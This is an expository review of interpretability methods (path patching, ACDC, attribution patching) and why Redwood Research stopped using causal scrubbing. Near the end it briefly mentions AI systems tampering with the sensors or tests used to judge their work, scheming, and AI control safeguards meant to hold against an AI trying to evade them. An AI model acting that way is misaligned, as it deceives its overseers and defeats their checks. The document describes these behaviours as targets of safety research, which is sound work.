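Four researchers at Redwood, including Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who was also an author of causal scrubbing, described path patching in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. A hypothesis in this method is a list of paths through the network, from input to output, that are supposed to carry a behaviour on a given dataset. The experimenter takes a reference input $x_r$ and a counterfactual input $x_c$, which may be another text from the same data. The listed paths receive the reference input and all other paths receive the counterfactual. If the hypothesis is right, the network should give the same output as it does on the reference alone.

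The paper's running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add their output to a running sum:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path. Giving each appearance its own label produces the treeified network:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Suppose $x$ is a single digit, $f_0$ multiplies it by ten, and $f_1$ returns the last digit of its input. On the reference input 3, $f_0$ gives 30, $f_1$ receives 33 and returns 3, and the output is 33 + 3 = 36. A researcher suspects $f_1$ doesn't use $f_0$'s output, which would make the path labelled $x_3$ unimportant. With 7 as the counterfactual input on that path, $f_1$ receives 70 + 3 and still returns 3, so the output is still 36 and the claim passes. If $f_1$ added up the digits instead, patching the path would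 raise the output from 39 to 43 and the claim would fail.

Ordinary activation patching could not have tested this claim. Replacing $f_0$'s output everywhere changes the answer from 36 to 76, which shows that $f_0$ affects the answer but not whether $f_1$ depends on $f_0$.

Path patching keeps two parts of causal scrubbing, a separate copy of the input for every path and replacement activations from real inputs, but drops the interpretation graph. Suppose the researcher wrongly believes that $f_1$ checks whether the digit is odd. In causal scrubbing, this belief would permit swapping the 3 that reaches $f_1$ directly for a 7, and the output would change to 40, exposing the mistake. Path patching can't express this belief. The important paths always keep the reference input, so the method never tests whether two inputs are interchangeable at a node.

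In exchange, the test takes much less compute. All the unimportant paths share the same counterfactual input, so the software can compute a repeated term such as $f_0(x_c)$ once and store it. There were other reasons for sharing the input, including that separate inputs can produce values the network never receives in a normal run. Suppose three identical nodes each output +1 or −1 and a later node averages them. The average is +1 or −1 in a normal run or with one shared counterfactual, but it could be 1/3 with three separate ones.

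The authors also changed the score. For each pair of inputs they measured the gap $\delta$ between the patched network's result and the original's, and averaged the gaps:

$$\text{unexplained effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big]$$

Here $G_H$ is the network patched according to hypothesis $H$. The proportion explained is 100% minus the ratio of this average to the same average for a baseline hypothesis, which treats the parts thought to carry the behaviour as unimportant. For the induction heads, the authors took $\delta$ to be the absolute difference in loss on each example, which avoids the cancellation described in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. They also warned that poor hypotheses look nearly perfect when the network is very confident, as had happened with the bracket checker, and suggested measuring against a uniform guess in such cases.

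### Induction heads again

The team returned to Redwood's two-layer model and its induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, this time measuring the loss on every token of ordinary web text. A hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than treating every path through the two heads as unimportant. The standard explanation, that only the previous-token head and the direct routes from the embeddings matter, scored 28.2%.

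Letting the induction heads read the current token through all the first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, and extending the queries and keys to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Both corrections had also helped in the causal scrubbing experiments. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier 35% and 76%, which came from average losses on tokens chosen because induction helps predict them.

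To find what its hypothesis still missed, "Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" fixed one text, sampled many counterfactuals, and marked the tokens on which the patched model did worse or better than the original. The patched model did worse on words such as "Newport" when they had already occurred. The paper proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler than induction, called parroting, which makes the model more likely to predict a word that has already appeared, whatever preceded it. Adding the paths that parroting needs raised the proportion explained to 73.5%.

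One token in that text shows why the score uses absolute differences. "Newport Folk" had appeared earlier, so the model expected "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the actual word was "Jazz". The patched model had a lower loss on "Jazz" because it was worse at induction. An average of signed differences would have counted this in the hypothesis's favor, but the new score counted it as an error.

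The exact percentages are uncertain because the text gives the baseline effect as 0.702, while a table gives 0.432 for the full dataset, and neither figure yields 55.2% when combined with the published unexplained effect of 0.244. The order of the improvements is probably more reliable than their size. The score shows that certain paths carry more of the behaviour, but the claim that head 1.5 parrots rests on the marked text and the head's attention patterns.

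A carefully chosen counterfactual can make a claim quite specific. The team prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Patching in the head's activation from a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0%. The team took this as consistent with the head helping the model recognise that a number is present, but not which number it is.

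They then built hypotheses for this task automatically, adding heads in order of how much each one affected the output. Two heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and eight of the 144 recovered 98.0%. They considered this method a crude starting point and warned that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If the output is decided by a majority vote among several identical heads, any majority of them explains the behaviour perfectly, and the score does not reveal the others.

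### An older method with the same name

Wang and colleagues introduced the name "path patching" in the IOI paper in November 2022, for a procedure with one sender head and one or more receivers, such as the inputs to the name movers. They gave the sender its activation from a different sentence, froze the other attention heads at their original values, and recorded the resulting values at the receivers. Then they ran the model on the original sentence again with the recorded values inserted, and measured the change in the logit difference.

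Freezing the other heads blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through any of them. Routes through MLPs stay open because the procedure recomputes the MLPs.

The IOI team measured the importance of one connection by disturbing it and looking for a change in the output. The 2023 method disturbs everything that a hypothesis leaves out and checks whether the output stays the same. It can handle any number of paths at once, and it scores a whole explanation, as causal scrubbing was designed to do.

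### How ACDC finds a circuit

Path patching tests a list of paths that researchers must supply themselves. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Arthur Conmy and four co-authors, described how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decided how finely to divide the network, and then ran a long series of patching experiments to discard the parts the behaviour did not need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching stage.

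The researcher supplies a computational graph, prompts that elicit the behaviour, matching "corrupted" prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$. For IOI, a corrupted prompt might have the same form but name three different people, so that no name occurs twice.

1. It runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation.
2. It starts with the complete graph as the candidate circuit and sorts the nodes from output to input.
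3. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time. It cuts an edge by giving the node the sender's stored activation in place of the current one.
4. It measures how far the candidate's predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence averaged over the prompts. If the cut raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, the edge stays cut for good. Otherwise the algorithm restores it.
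5. When it has tried every edge, the edges that remain are the circuit.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the candidate circuit's divergence is 0.20. Cutting one edge raises it to 0.23, an increase of 0.03, so the algorithm discards that edge. Cutting the next would raise it to 0.31, an increase of 0.08, so that edge stays. The threshold limits the increase from each cut but not the total, so small increases can add up over thousands of edges.

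Working backwards saves effort because once the algorithm has cut every edge leaving a head, the edges into that head can no longer affect the output, so they fail the test too.

In an appendix, Conmy and his co-authors wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired their work. They described each cut ACDC makes as a test of a new causal scrubbing hypothesis from a very small class. In these hypotheses, an important node has a unique value for every input, so the algorithm may not swap its activation. All unimportant nodes take their values from the same second input.

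ACDC is also less expressive than path patching, because it removes edges instead of paths and each node has only one value per run. Suppose head B reads from heads A and E, and heads C and D both read from B. Path patching can test the claim that C uses only the information B got from A, and D only the information B got from E. In ACDC, C and D either receive the same value from B or lose their connection to it. Because of this restriction, ACDC needs only ordinary runs of the model and avoids the exponentially large tree that makes detailed causal scrubbing hypotheses take so much compute to test.

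### What it recovered

The abstract of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that, on the Greater-Than task, ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a year later than 1517. The 68 edges included all five types of component in the known circuit.

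The figure is accurate, but it makes ACDC look more successful than it was. The team's version of the known circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found 26% of them. That version is approximate, because the team simplified some of the connections the original researchers described. The run used a threshold of 0.01585 and the task's own metric, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, rather than the KL divergence. Over the whole range of thresholds, ACDC did badly on Greater-Than with that metric, as the next table shows.

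The team scored each method by how well it separated the edges of a known circuit from the other edges as the threshold varied. A perfect score is 1, and random selection would normally score about 0.5, though the team's cautious way of joining the measured points lowers the scores.

| Known circuit | Corrupted activations, KL divergence | Corrupted activations, task's own metric | Zeros, KL divergence |
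|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring completion | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

With corrupted activations and the KL divergence, ACDC beat both older pruning methods that the team adapted for comparison, though sometimes narrowly. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 and the better of the two older methods scored 0.823.

The IOI run in the paper's main illustration took eight minutes on one GPU. It found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, and these nine were enough to do the task. But it missed most of the known circuit, including the heads that lower the correct answer's logit. The appendix is inconsistent about the previous-token heads, which it counts among the nine in one place and lists as missing in another.

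With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This circuit contained both missing classes, but also several heads that the original study had not documented. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI and Greater-Than, but none of the runs described here did so.

In the docstring task, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function with the next variable name. Researchers had already traced this behaviour to a few attention heads. ACDC returned 34 edges, close to the 37 in the manual circuit. It also identified the position of a head that the original researchers had added later to improve performance without knowing where it belonged.

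Matching a known circuit is informative only to the extent that the known circuit is accurate. The full docstring model favoured the correct name by 0.48 logits on average. The manual circuit favoured a wrong name by 1.6, and the closely matching circuit that ACDC found favoured a wrong name by 1.7. A larger ACDC circuit, with 98 edges, favoured the correct name by 0.32. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that circuits reported by people probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

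### What it missed

ACDC often omits components that work against the right answer. If the metric is the logit difference, cutting a head that lowers the logit of "Mary" improves the score, so the algorithm always discards it. Cutting such a head does increase the KL divergence, because the circuit's predictions move away from the model's. Even with that metric, ACDC kept the negative heads in the IOI circuit only at very small thresholds.

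Backup components cause a different error. In a tiny transformer built for the ACDC paper, either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, as in a logical OR. ACDC removes the first head because the second still produces the answer. It then keeps the second, because removing both would destroy the answer. The resulting circuit contains only one of the heads, and which one depends on the order of the search. The path patching paper describes the same difficulty in its example of voters.

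ACDC's results also depended heavily on the choice of replacement activations. Two of the test cases were transformers compiled from known programs, one that computes proportions in a list and one that reverses a list. With corrupted activations and the tasks' own metric, ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200. With zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly. Redwood's case against zeros rested on how trained networks respond to unfamiliar values, and a compiled network may not respond the same way. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" concluded that ACDC was not robust and that researchers could automate only part of the search with it.

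### Where, but not what

ACDC returns a circuit as a set of unlabelled nodes and edges, which identifies where in the network a computation takes place but not what any component computes. Chan and colleagues described causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate hypotheses about the information present at every part of a model. ACDC cannot test those hypotheses because its search does not take claims about information as input.

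An early application shows how much work remains after the search. Another team used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small chooses "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". The corrupted prompts began with "That person", which doesn't indicate gender. ACDC returned a subgraph in which the signal travels from the name through the layer 7 MLP at the word "is" to two late heads that produce the pronoun. A researcher might not have guessed that "is" would hold the information.

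The subgraph does not establish that the signal at "is" represents gender. It could represent the name itself, or whatever "Dave" and "he" have in common in the model's training text. The team checked the attention patterns in normal runs and patched individual routes to confirm that the pathway mattered. To test what the signal represents, they could have used causal scrubbing, replacing the signal from "Dave" with the signal from another male name and checking that the model still predicted "he". The corrupted prompts in an ACDC run do not make this comparison.

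The granularity of the graph also limits what a circuit can show. One head in the docstring model does two jobs at different token positions. To save time, the team did not split heads by position for that task, so their graph shows a single head with several connections. A finer graph would separate the two jobs but would not show what each one is.

Conmy and his co-authors saw ACDC and causal scrubbing as complementary, with ACDC making a coarse search over hypotheses and causal scrubbing then testing detailed claims about the result. One of ACDC's authors described them as different steps in a project in a reply to a reader.

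### Faster searches

ACDC tests each hypothesis quickly, but it tests one for every edge. On GPT-2 small, that can mean about 32,000 trials, each over the whole set of prompts. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described a way to estimate all the patches at once. The method treats the model's response to a small change as linear. For each activation $a$, the researcher multiplies the difference between its clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the metric $P$ at the corrupted value:

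$$\Delta P \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}$$

If patching would raise an activation from 2.0 to 3.0 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to obtain gradients, gives all the gradients. Nanda estimated that for every head and position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching each one separately.

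The approximation is good for small activations, such as one head's output, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. It also estimates the effect of each change with everything else held fixed, so it misses interactions between components. Nanda recommended using it to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then check with "more rigorous techniques like causal scrubbing".

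Later in 2023, Conmy and two colleagues, Aaquib Syed and Can Rager, applied the idea to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching, estimates each edge's effect and keeps the edges with the highest estimates. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues then used integrated gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful. Integrated gradients accumulate the gradient at points between two inputs, which helps when the response is far from linear. An updated version of the ACDC paper described edge attribution patching as very effective but no better than ACDC at finding both inputs of an OR gate.

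All these methods start again for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a single program to find circuits for many behaviours, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For each behaviour, integrated-gradient estimates first reduce GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. At each step, the program then removes a batch of up to 30 edges, removes all of one component's outgoing edges, or stops. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if the circuit's predictions differ too much from the model's.

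The training set contained four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. Khadka then applied the program, without further training, to seven new behaviours. For the six with published circuits, it recovered 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named, but the circuits it found were large. For a simple logical puzzle, the circuit had 1,175 edges and scored 0.826 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the model. Brief extra training on that puzzle reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised the score to 0.920.

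Khadka acknowledged that the program does not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or efficiency. The result is evidence that a search procedure can carry over between behaviours, at least within one small model and when another method has already selected the candidates. Khadka automated only the search, so researchers must still work out what each component in these circuits computes.

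### Direct descent and parallel roots

There is direct evidence that path patching and ACDC descend from causal scrubbing. Goldowsky-Dill co-wrote the work on both causal scrubbing and path patching, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* calls the newer method "a simpler special case of causal scrubbing". Adrià Garriga-Alonso was an author of both causal scrubbing and ACDC. Much of the work on ACDC took place in REMIX, a research programme at Redwood, as Bau Lab's university course page *Automatic Circuit Discovery* also notes. The ACDC paper thanks Lawrence Chan for helping to frame its contributions and Buck Shlegeris for conversations that shaped the algorithm. Nate Thomas, another author of causal scrubbing, thought of the name ACDC.

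The two methods drew on other work too. Conmy had also helped write the IOI paper, and ACDC follows the manual search that researchers on that project and others had carried out. Path patching calculates a version of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl had called a path-specific effect, a quantity from the general theory of causation. Vig and colleagues had applied Pearl's ideas to language models in 2020, for instance by replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" and tracing which components changed the next word from "she" to "he".

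The practice of inserting activations from other inputs also has more than one source. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version of causal abstraction analysis on language models in 2020, two years before causal scrubbing. The ACDC paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, credits the Stanford group with prescribing such swaps and Redwood with the argument for preferring them to zeros and averages. It says that ACDC adopted the practice because more interpretability projects were using it.

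Automated search would probably have developed without causal scrubbing. The two pruning methods that ACDC was compared with date from 2019 and 2021, and needed only modest changes to find circuits. Attribution patching, which the faster searches use, began as a project at Anthropic, where Nanda worked with several of the researchers behind the induction heads paper.

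## Why few people used it, and why Redwood stopped, 2023 to 2024

Parts of causal scrubbing came into wider use through path patching and ACDC, but few people ran the full method. On 2 January 2024 Buck Shlegeris, one of its eight authors, reviewed the project in a comment under Redwood Research's main post. He spoke only for himself, though he credited other people with many of the ideas.

He still thought the work was a solid contribution, and that its score was by far the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. But he thought its main output was negative results about interpretability, namely the low scores of December 2022. Those results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, and he was glad they had. As far as he could tell, they had not much influenced other people's work, so he rated the project's impact as somewhat low.

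Shlegeris suspected three main reasons why so few people had built on the method. It was moderately annoying to implement. It made explanations look bad, in his opinion because they were unimpressive, so researchers had little incentive to get it working. And interpretability researchers put little effort into checking whether their explanations were faithful. He added that Redwood had failed to persuade many of them that a low score means an explanation is wrong in an important way.

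He also no longer considered measures of faithfulness very important. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of what happens inside a model larger than a toy, and he expected that nobody would. He wished Redwood had never researched interpretability, and valued causal scrubbing for helping convince the group to stop.

### The people who ran it

A co-author replied that the method had seen more use than this suggested, mostly on very small models and with decent success. The first example was modular arithmetic, in which a small network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Researchers had explained such a network as working with a handful of "key frequencies". They had tested this with zero ablation and found that removing the key frequencies raised the loss greatly, while removing others had no effect. The co-author tested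 these hypotheses with a new implementation of causal scrubbing and found that the modular arithmetic results held up quite well. The co-author also tested explanations of group composition, a generalisation of modular arithmetic, but did not report how well they held up.

The second example came from Stephen Casper's interpretability challenges, in which he trained networks on secret rules and invited other researchers to work out the rules from the networks. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim solved two of the challenges and confirmed their solutions with tests in the style of causal scrubbing. The co-author also mentioned Erik Jenner's closely related research, which was still active.

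The uses outside Redwood's own December posts make a short list.

| Who ran it | What they tested | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Variengien, at Redwood | Routes in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit | 50% and 22% of the effect recovered |
| *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* | Small hand-built programs | Sensible rankings, but some wrong hypotheses passed |
| A co-author | Toy networks for modular arithmetic and group composition | Modular arithmetic held up "quite well" |
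| Hobbhahn and Heimersheim | Two of Casper's challenge networks | Tests in the same style supported their solutions |

Only the first row concerns a language model that learned from ordinary text, and it has the worst scores. The other three concern small networks whose tasks had exact rules. The explanations therefore did well in the cases where Redwood's doubts were weakest, and these results provide little evidence about whether people can explain larger models faithfully.

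Far more work mentions causal scrubbing than runs it. *The Hydra Effect*, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* and the 2025 theory paper from Geiger's group all discuss the method or its form of ablation, but none of them needed the recursive algorithm. Only seven posts are tagged for causal scrubbing on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the discussion. Redwood Research wrote four, the *Practical Pitfalls* team wrote one, and the other two are Joseph Miller's guide to fast patching and Oliver Daniels's post on heuristic estimation. The tag misses some relevant work, including the uses that the co-author listed, but it is hard to find a published run of the full algorithm on a language model after Redwood's own.

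### Code, cost and training

When a reader asked for an open-source implementation, Redwood Research first replied that it had none but hoped to release one within weeks. Another reader wrote a version over a weekend that seemed to work on the one example they tried, though they thought it was probably very limited compared with Redwood's. Redwood later released its code with teaching material, but a team member advised people to write the algorithm from scratch, because the released software would probably be more trouble than it was worth unless they had another reason to use it.

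Most of the work in causal scrubbing is writing the hypothesis, with its two graphs, and finding a dataset with enough inputs that agree at each node. Researchers have to repeat much of this for each new hypothesis. The weekend version suggests that the recursion is not the obstacle, and the published pseudocode is only a few dozen lines long. Cath, who posted reading notes on the sequence, followed the idea without much trouble but concluded that the algorithm looked "pretty hard to implement".

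The compute required made things worse, since testing a detailed hypothesis can take exponentially many runs. But compute alone is a poor explanation for why few researchers used causal scrubbing, because ACDC could take hours on GPT-2 small and still became a standard method. The bigger difference is probably that researchers using ACDC supply prompts, a metric and a threshold and get back a circuit, whereas with causal scrubbing they have to supply a finished explanation and get back a number that is usually disappointing.

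Redwood also tried to train people. Thomas and his colleagues invited applications to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), a research programme in Berkeley. In a comment under the main post, Nanda hoped that REMIX would show whether causal scrubbing could find circuits as well as verify them. Someone replied that finding them had already proved fairly easy. The method was to resample each head and MLP in turn, keep those that mattered most to the model's performance, and repeat the search among the nodes that fed into them. Nanda looked forward to the first paper with an interesting circuit "entirely derived by causal scrubbing".

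The search in that reply is close to what ACDC does, and much of the work on ACDC took place at REMIX. So REMIX, which could have given causal scrubbing more users, instead helped develop a simpler method that many of them would have preferred. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a paper by an outside team, did use the full method, but with help from Redwood that few other groups could have counted on.

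Causal scrubbing may have reached fewer readers because it was published as forum posts, but that can't be the main reason few researchers used it. Chan and colleagues had a draft laid out like a paper, but they released the finished work as posts and asked people to cite it as a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers who follow only journals and conferences could easily have missed it. However, the people best placed to use the method did read the posts. Nanda commented on them, researchers linked to the Stanford group's work pointed out the overlap, and the ACDC team drew on them directly. Most of these researchers still chose other methods.

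### Low scores and indifference

The co-author agreed with Shlegeris that few researchers adopted the method partly because it often gave unfavorable results. A team that has reported 87% faithfulness for a circuit has no incentive to run a harsher test that may return 22%.

Yet researchers did publish mediocre scores in this period. In the path patching paper, the standard account of induction heads scored 28.2%. Nanda described another case in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue posted on LessWrong on 1 December 2023. Three researchers he had mentored studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small and argued that its function is copy suppression, which means lowering the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. On ordinary text, this account recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss, and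 a more specific version recovered 30–40%. The team probably found it easier to publish these scores because it had designed the test around its own claim, so readers could see what the unexplained part consisted of.

The IOI and ACDC papers both measured faithfulness, so Shlegeris's charge that the field did not care about it is too strong. They measured whether a set of components is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what each component computes, and few researchers tested those.

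Redwood failed to persuade people, as he remarked, for a simpler reason. In early 2023, one of the authors publicly admitted not knowing what the scores meant. Researchers deciding then whether to spend weeks on the method could not expect even its inventors to know how to interpret the results. Redwood then left the field before finishing the repairs it had proposed, such as the adversary and the generalised version with graded swaps.

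Each of these causes would have produced the same outcome, and nobody has surveyed people who read the posts and decided not to use the method. What users and authors wrote at the time directly supports two of the causes, the difficulty of writing a hypothesis and uncertainty about the scores. It is plausible that researchers also avoided the method to protect their results, but this rests on the opinions of two of its authors.

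### Redwood leaves interpretability

Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, another of the eight authors, gave a fuller account of the decision in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. Shlegeris said the group changed its mind in late 2022, when it applied its new score to several explanations and found the numbers unimpressive. They had really believed that these explanations were good, he said, and the results "kind of shook us a little".

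Causal scrubbing was half of the evidence, and the other half was a project that Greenblatt never published. He wanted to know how language models with two to four layers predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He chose this question because the choice between those words accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, not because he expected a tidy answer. He thought most interpretability research suffers from a streetlight effect, in which people study the behaviours and components that are easiest to understand.

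Greenblatt rewrote the models as a sum of terms. First-order terms describe how each word separately affects the prediction, and higher-order terms describe corrections that depend on combinations of words. He read large amounts of web text to see what the terms were doing, and found a great many small rules of thumb. For example, a head might attend slightly more to a capitalized word, while another term subtracted part of the effect. He found no simple way to write these rules down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another machine learning model.

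He therefore warned about experiments that change one component and observe an effect. Such an experiment can show that a mechanism is part of how the model produces a behaviour, but researchers often then describe it as *the* mechanism, without asking what fraction of the effect it accounts for. Many smaller mechanisms may account for the rest.

Greenblatt's study fills a gap in the published results, because Redwood chose its three published cases partly because they were easy to explain. But it is much weaker evidence, since nobody outside Redwood can check it and the method worked best on specially built models with a simplified mathematical form. Greenblatt warned that the findings might not fully carry over to larger models, though he thought that size mostly does not help.

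Both men criticized how Redwood had done the work. Shlegeris first suggested that Redwood should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting what they saw, without requiring every project to serve a plan. Greenblatt thought that "not do interpretability" would have been a reasonable policy, and Shlegeris agreed. He would rather have spent the time on how quickly AI might advance and what a plan for making it safe should contain.

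Redwood's next projects used model internals without trying to reverse engineer them. One was a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, where an AI system interferes with the sensors or tests that people use to judge its work. Later in 2023, the group turned to AI control, which became the centre of its research. The aim of control is to design safeguards that should hold even if the AI actively tries to get around them.

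### How much must an explanation explain?

Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Nanda had argued about the value of this line of research in the December 2023 dialogue, a month before the retrospective, with Oliver Habryka moderating. Nobody took an extreme position. Greenblatt opened by saying that mechanistic interpretability was far from useful and failed to explain much of what models do, but was a reasonable bet for some resources.

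His main argument concerned the threshold. A loss-recovered score compares an explanation with a crude baseline, such as predicting each word from the one before it. Nearly everything that separates a weak language model from that baseline is also something a strong model can do, so most of the score is available for explaining basic grammar. Take some invented numbers. The baseline has a loss of 5.00, a GPT-3.5-like model 2.06, and a GPT-4-like model 2.00. An explanation of the stronger model that recovers 98% of the difference has a loss of

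$$2.00 + 0.02 \times (5.00 - 2.00) = 2.06,$$

which is exactly the weaker model's loss. Everything that made the stronger model better could be in the missing 2%. Greenblatt put the real figure at about 98%, subject to checking, and concluded that explanations of large models need to reach roughly 99%. An explanation at 90% might cover only abilities that pose no danger.

The Redwood side preferred to convert an explanation's loss into the amount of training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. Each further improvement in loss takes more compute than the last, so a high percentage of loss recovered can correspond to a tiny percentage of the training compute. One of them thought that by such a measure, "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of induction heads. Nanda thought 1% was crazily low. On the ordinary scale, with mean ablation as the zero point, the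 estimate was 10–20%, which a Redwood participant said agreed with the causal scrubbing results. Redwood's December 2022 posts had reported 35% for the standard account of induction heads, on a different test.

Nanda called the argument about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compelling but resisted its conclusion. He thought that most of the safety-relevant difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, and that researchers could study those places directly. He also thought that explaining only the important part of a mechanism, or just its gist, might be useful. He argued that clumsy ablations that push the model into unfamiliar states might cause some of the missing performance, but the Redwood side saw no reason to blame the ablation before the explanation.

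His strongest evidence was that models have any legible structure at all. Heads that behave like induction heads turn up in models of many sizes, and some neurons respond mainly to French text. Nobody would find such things if networks were incomprehensible inside. The reply was that a model has several "French neurons", which cannot all be doing the same job, so the label "French" probably leaves out much of what makes each one useful.

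The two sides disagreed mostly about what partial explanations are worth, and less about the facts. Nanda expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, so he thought reaching 99% would be extraordinary. Greenblatt had found something very similar with "is" and "was". Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about mechanistic interpretability if it did need 99% to matter.

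Greenblatt's argument shows that a score of 90% is not enough to determine whether an explanation covers the abilities that matter. It does not quite show that such an explanation is worth little, since a researcher could have found exactly the dangerous mechanism and still score 90%. Greenblatt conceded this, which weakens the case for a 99% threshold and strengthens the case for some other kind of test.

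Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether high precision was achievable for smaller pieces of a network. John Wentworth agreed that 99% was a sensible everyday standard, but thought researchers could meet it without explaining a whole mechanism, by finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network. Rohin Shah answered that circuit research already attempts this, but that its circuits don't recover 99% of the loss even on single pieces of behaviour unless they are too large to be informative.

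Nanda also hoped that a better way of separating features would improve current explanations, which might be poor because networks store many features in overlapping combinations of neurons. The leading candidate was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The Redwood side found this hope coherent but said it needed its own justification, because mediocre results with existing methods could not support it.

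In comments to Greenblatt and colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq raised a deeper doubt, that the features a sparse autoencoder finds might describe the data rather than the model's computation. For example, the first half of a model that draws animals might turn a request into fifty numbers for things like furriness and tail length, and the second half might draw from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might well find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, although that half has no concept of either and would draw a unicorn if given suitable numbers. Sam Marks replied with an experiment on a small language model, Pythia-70m. He and his collaborators trained autoencoders on the model and on a copy with randomised weights, and the features from the randomised copy were much worse. The method must therefore pick up something the model has learned, but the experiment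 can't show that the model computes with those features.

### Judging by usefulness

Shlegeris's retrospective also recommended that people who work with model internals stop scoring faithfulness and instead show that their techniques improve performance on a downstream task, meaning a practical one outside interpretability. He suggested measurement tampering detection and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and researchers measure how far it surpasses the weaker model.

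The best argument for this is that it lets researchers compare methods. There is no obvious alternative to compare with a score of 72% on the bracket checker, but if a circuit analysis helps to catch a tampering model, researchers can test whether a simpler technique catches it more often. In the dialogue, for example, one participant hoped that interpretability could reveal scheming by showing "murder and deception" neurons active while a model answered an innocent question. A Redwood participant replied that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, would probably do this better and would not require explaining individual neurons.

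Greenblatt and Shlegeris pressed Nanda to give his students tests of this type. One suggestion was to choose a task that a small model does badly, extract an explanation from a large model, and add it to the small one. A good explanation should close about 80% of the performance gap between the two models. Nanda proposed looking for a small circuit that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage. The reply was that a list of heads would not be enough without explaining what the heads do, and Nanda agreed.

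Greenblatt wanted a study of why chat models refuse requests to include predictions that could turn out wrong, such as which innocent-looking prompts the model should refuse if the explanation is correct. A week after the dialogue, Andy Arditi published initial experiments on refusal in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

There are good arguments against relying on such tests alone. Nanda defended research that has no worked-out path to usefulness, as long as it looks promising and gets feedback from reality. Greenblatt partly agreed. He was willing to subsidise interpretability for a while even if other methods beat it, as long as researchers compared them honestly. Good tasks are also hard to build, as Redwood found with its own benchmark. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that the group spent a long time looking for suitable settings, that the models of the day were too weak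 for some of them, and that the simplest detection methods worked best.

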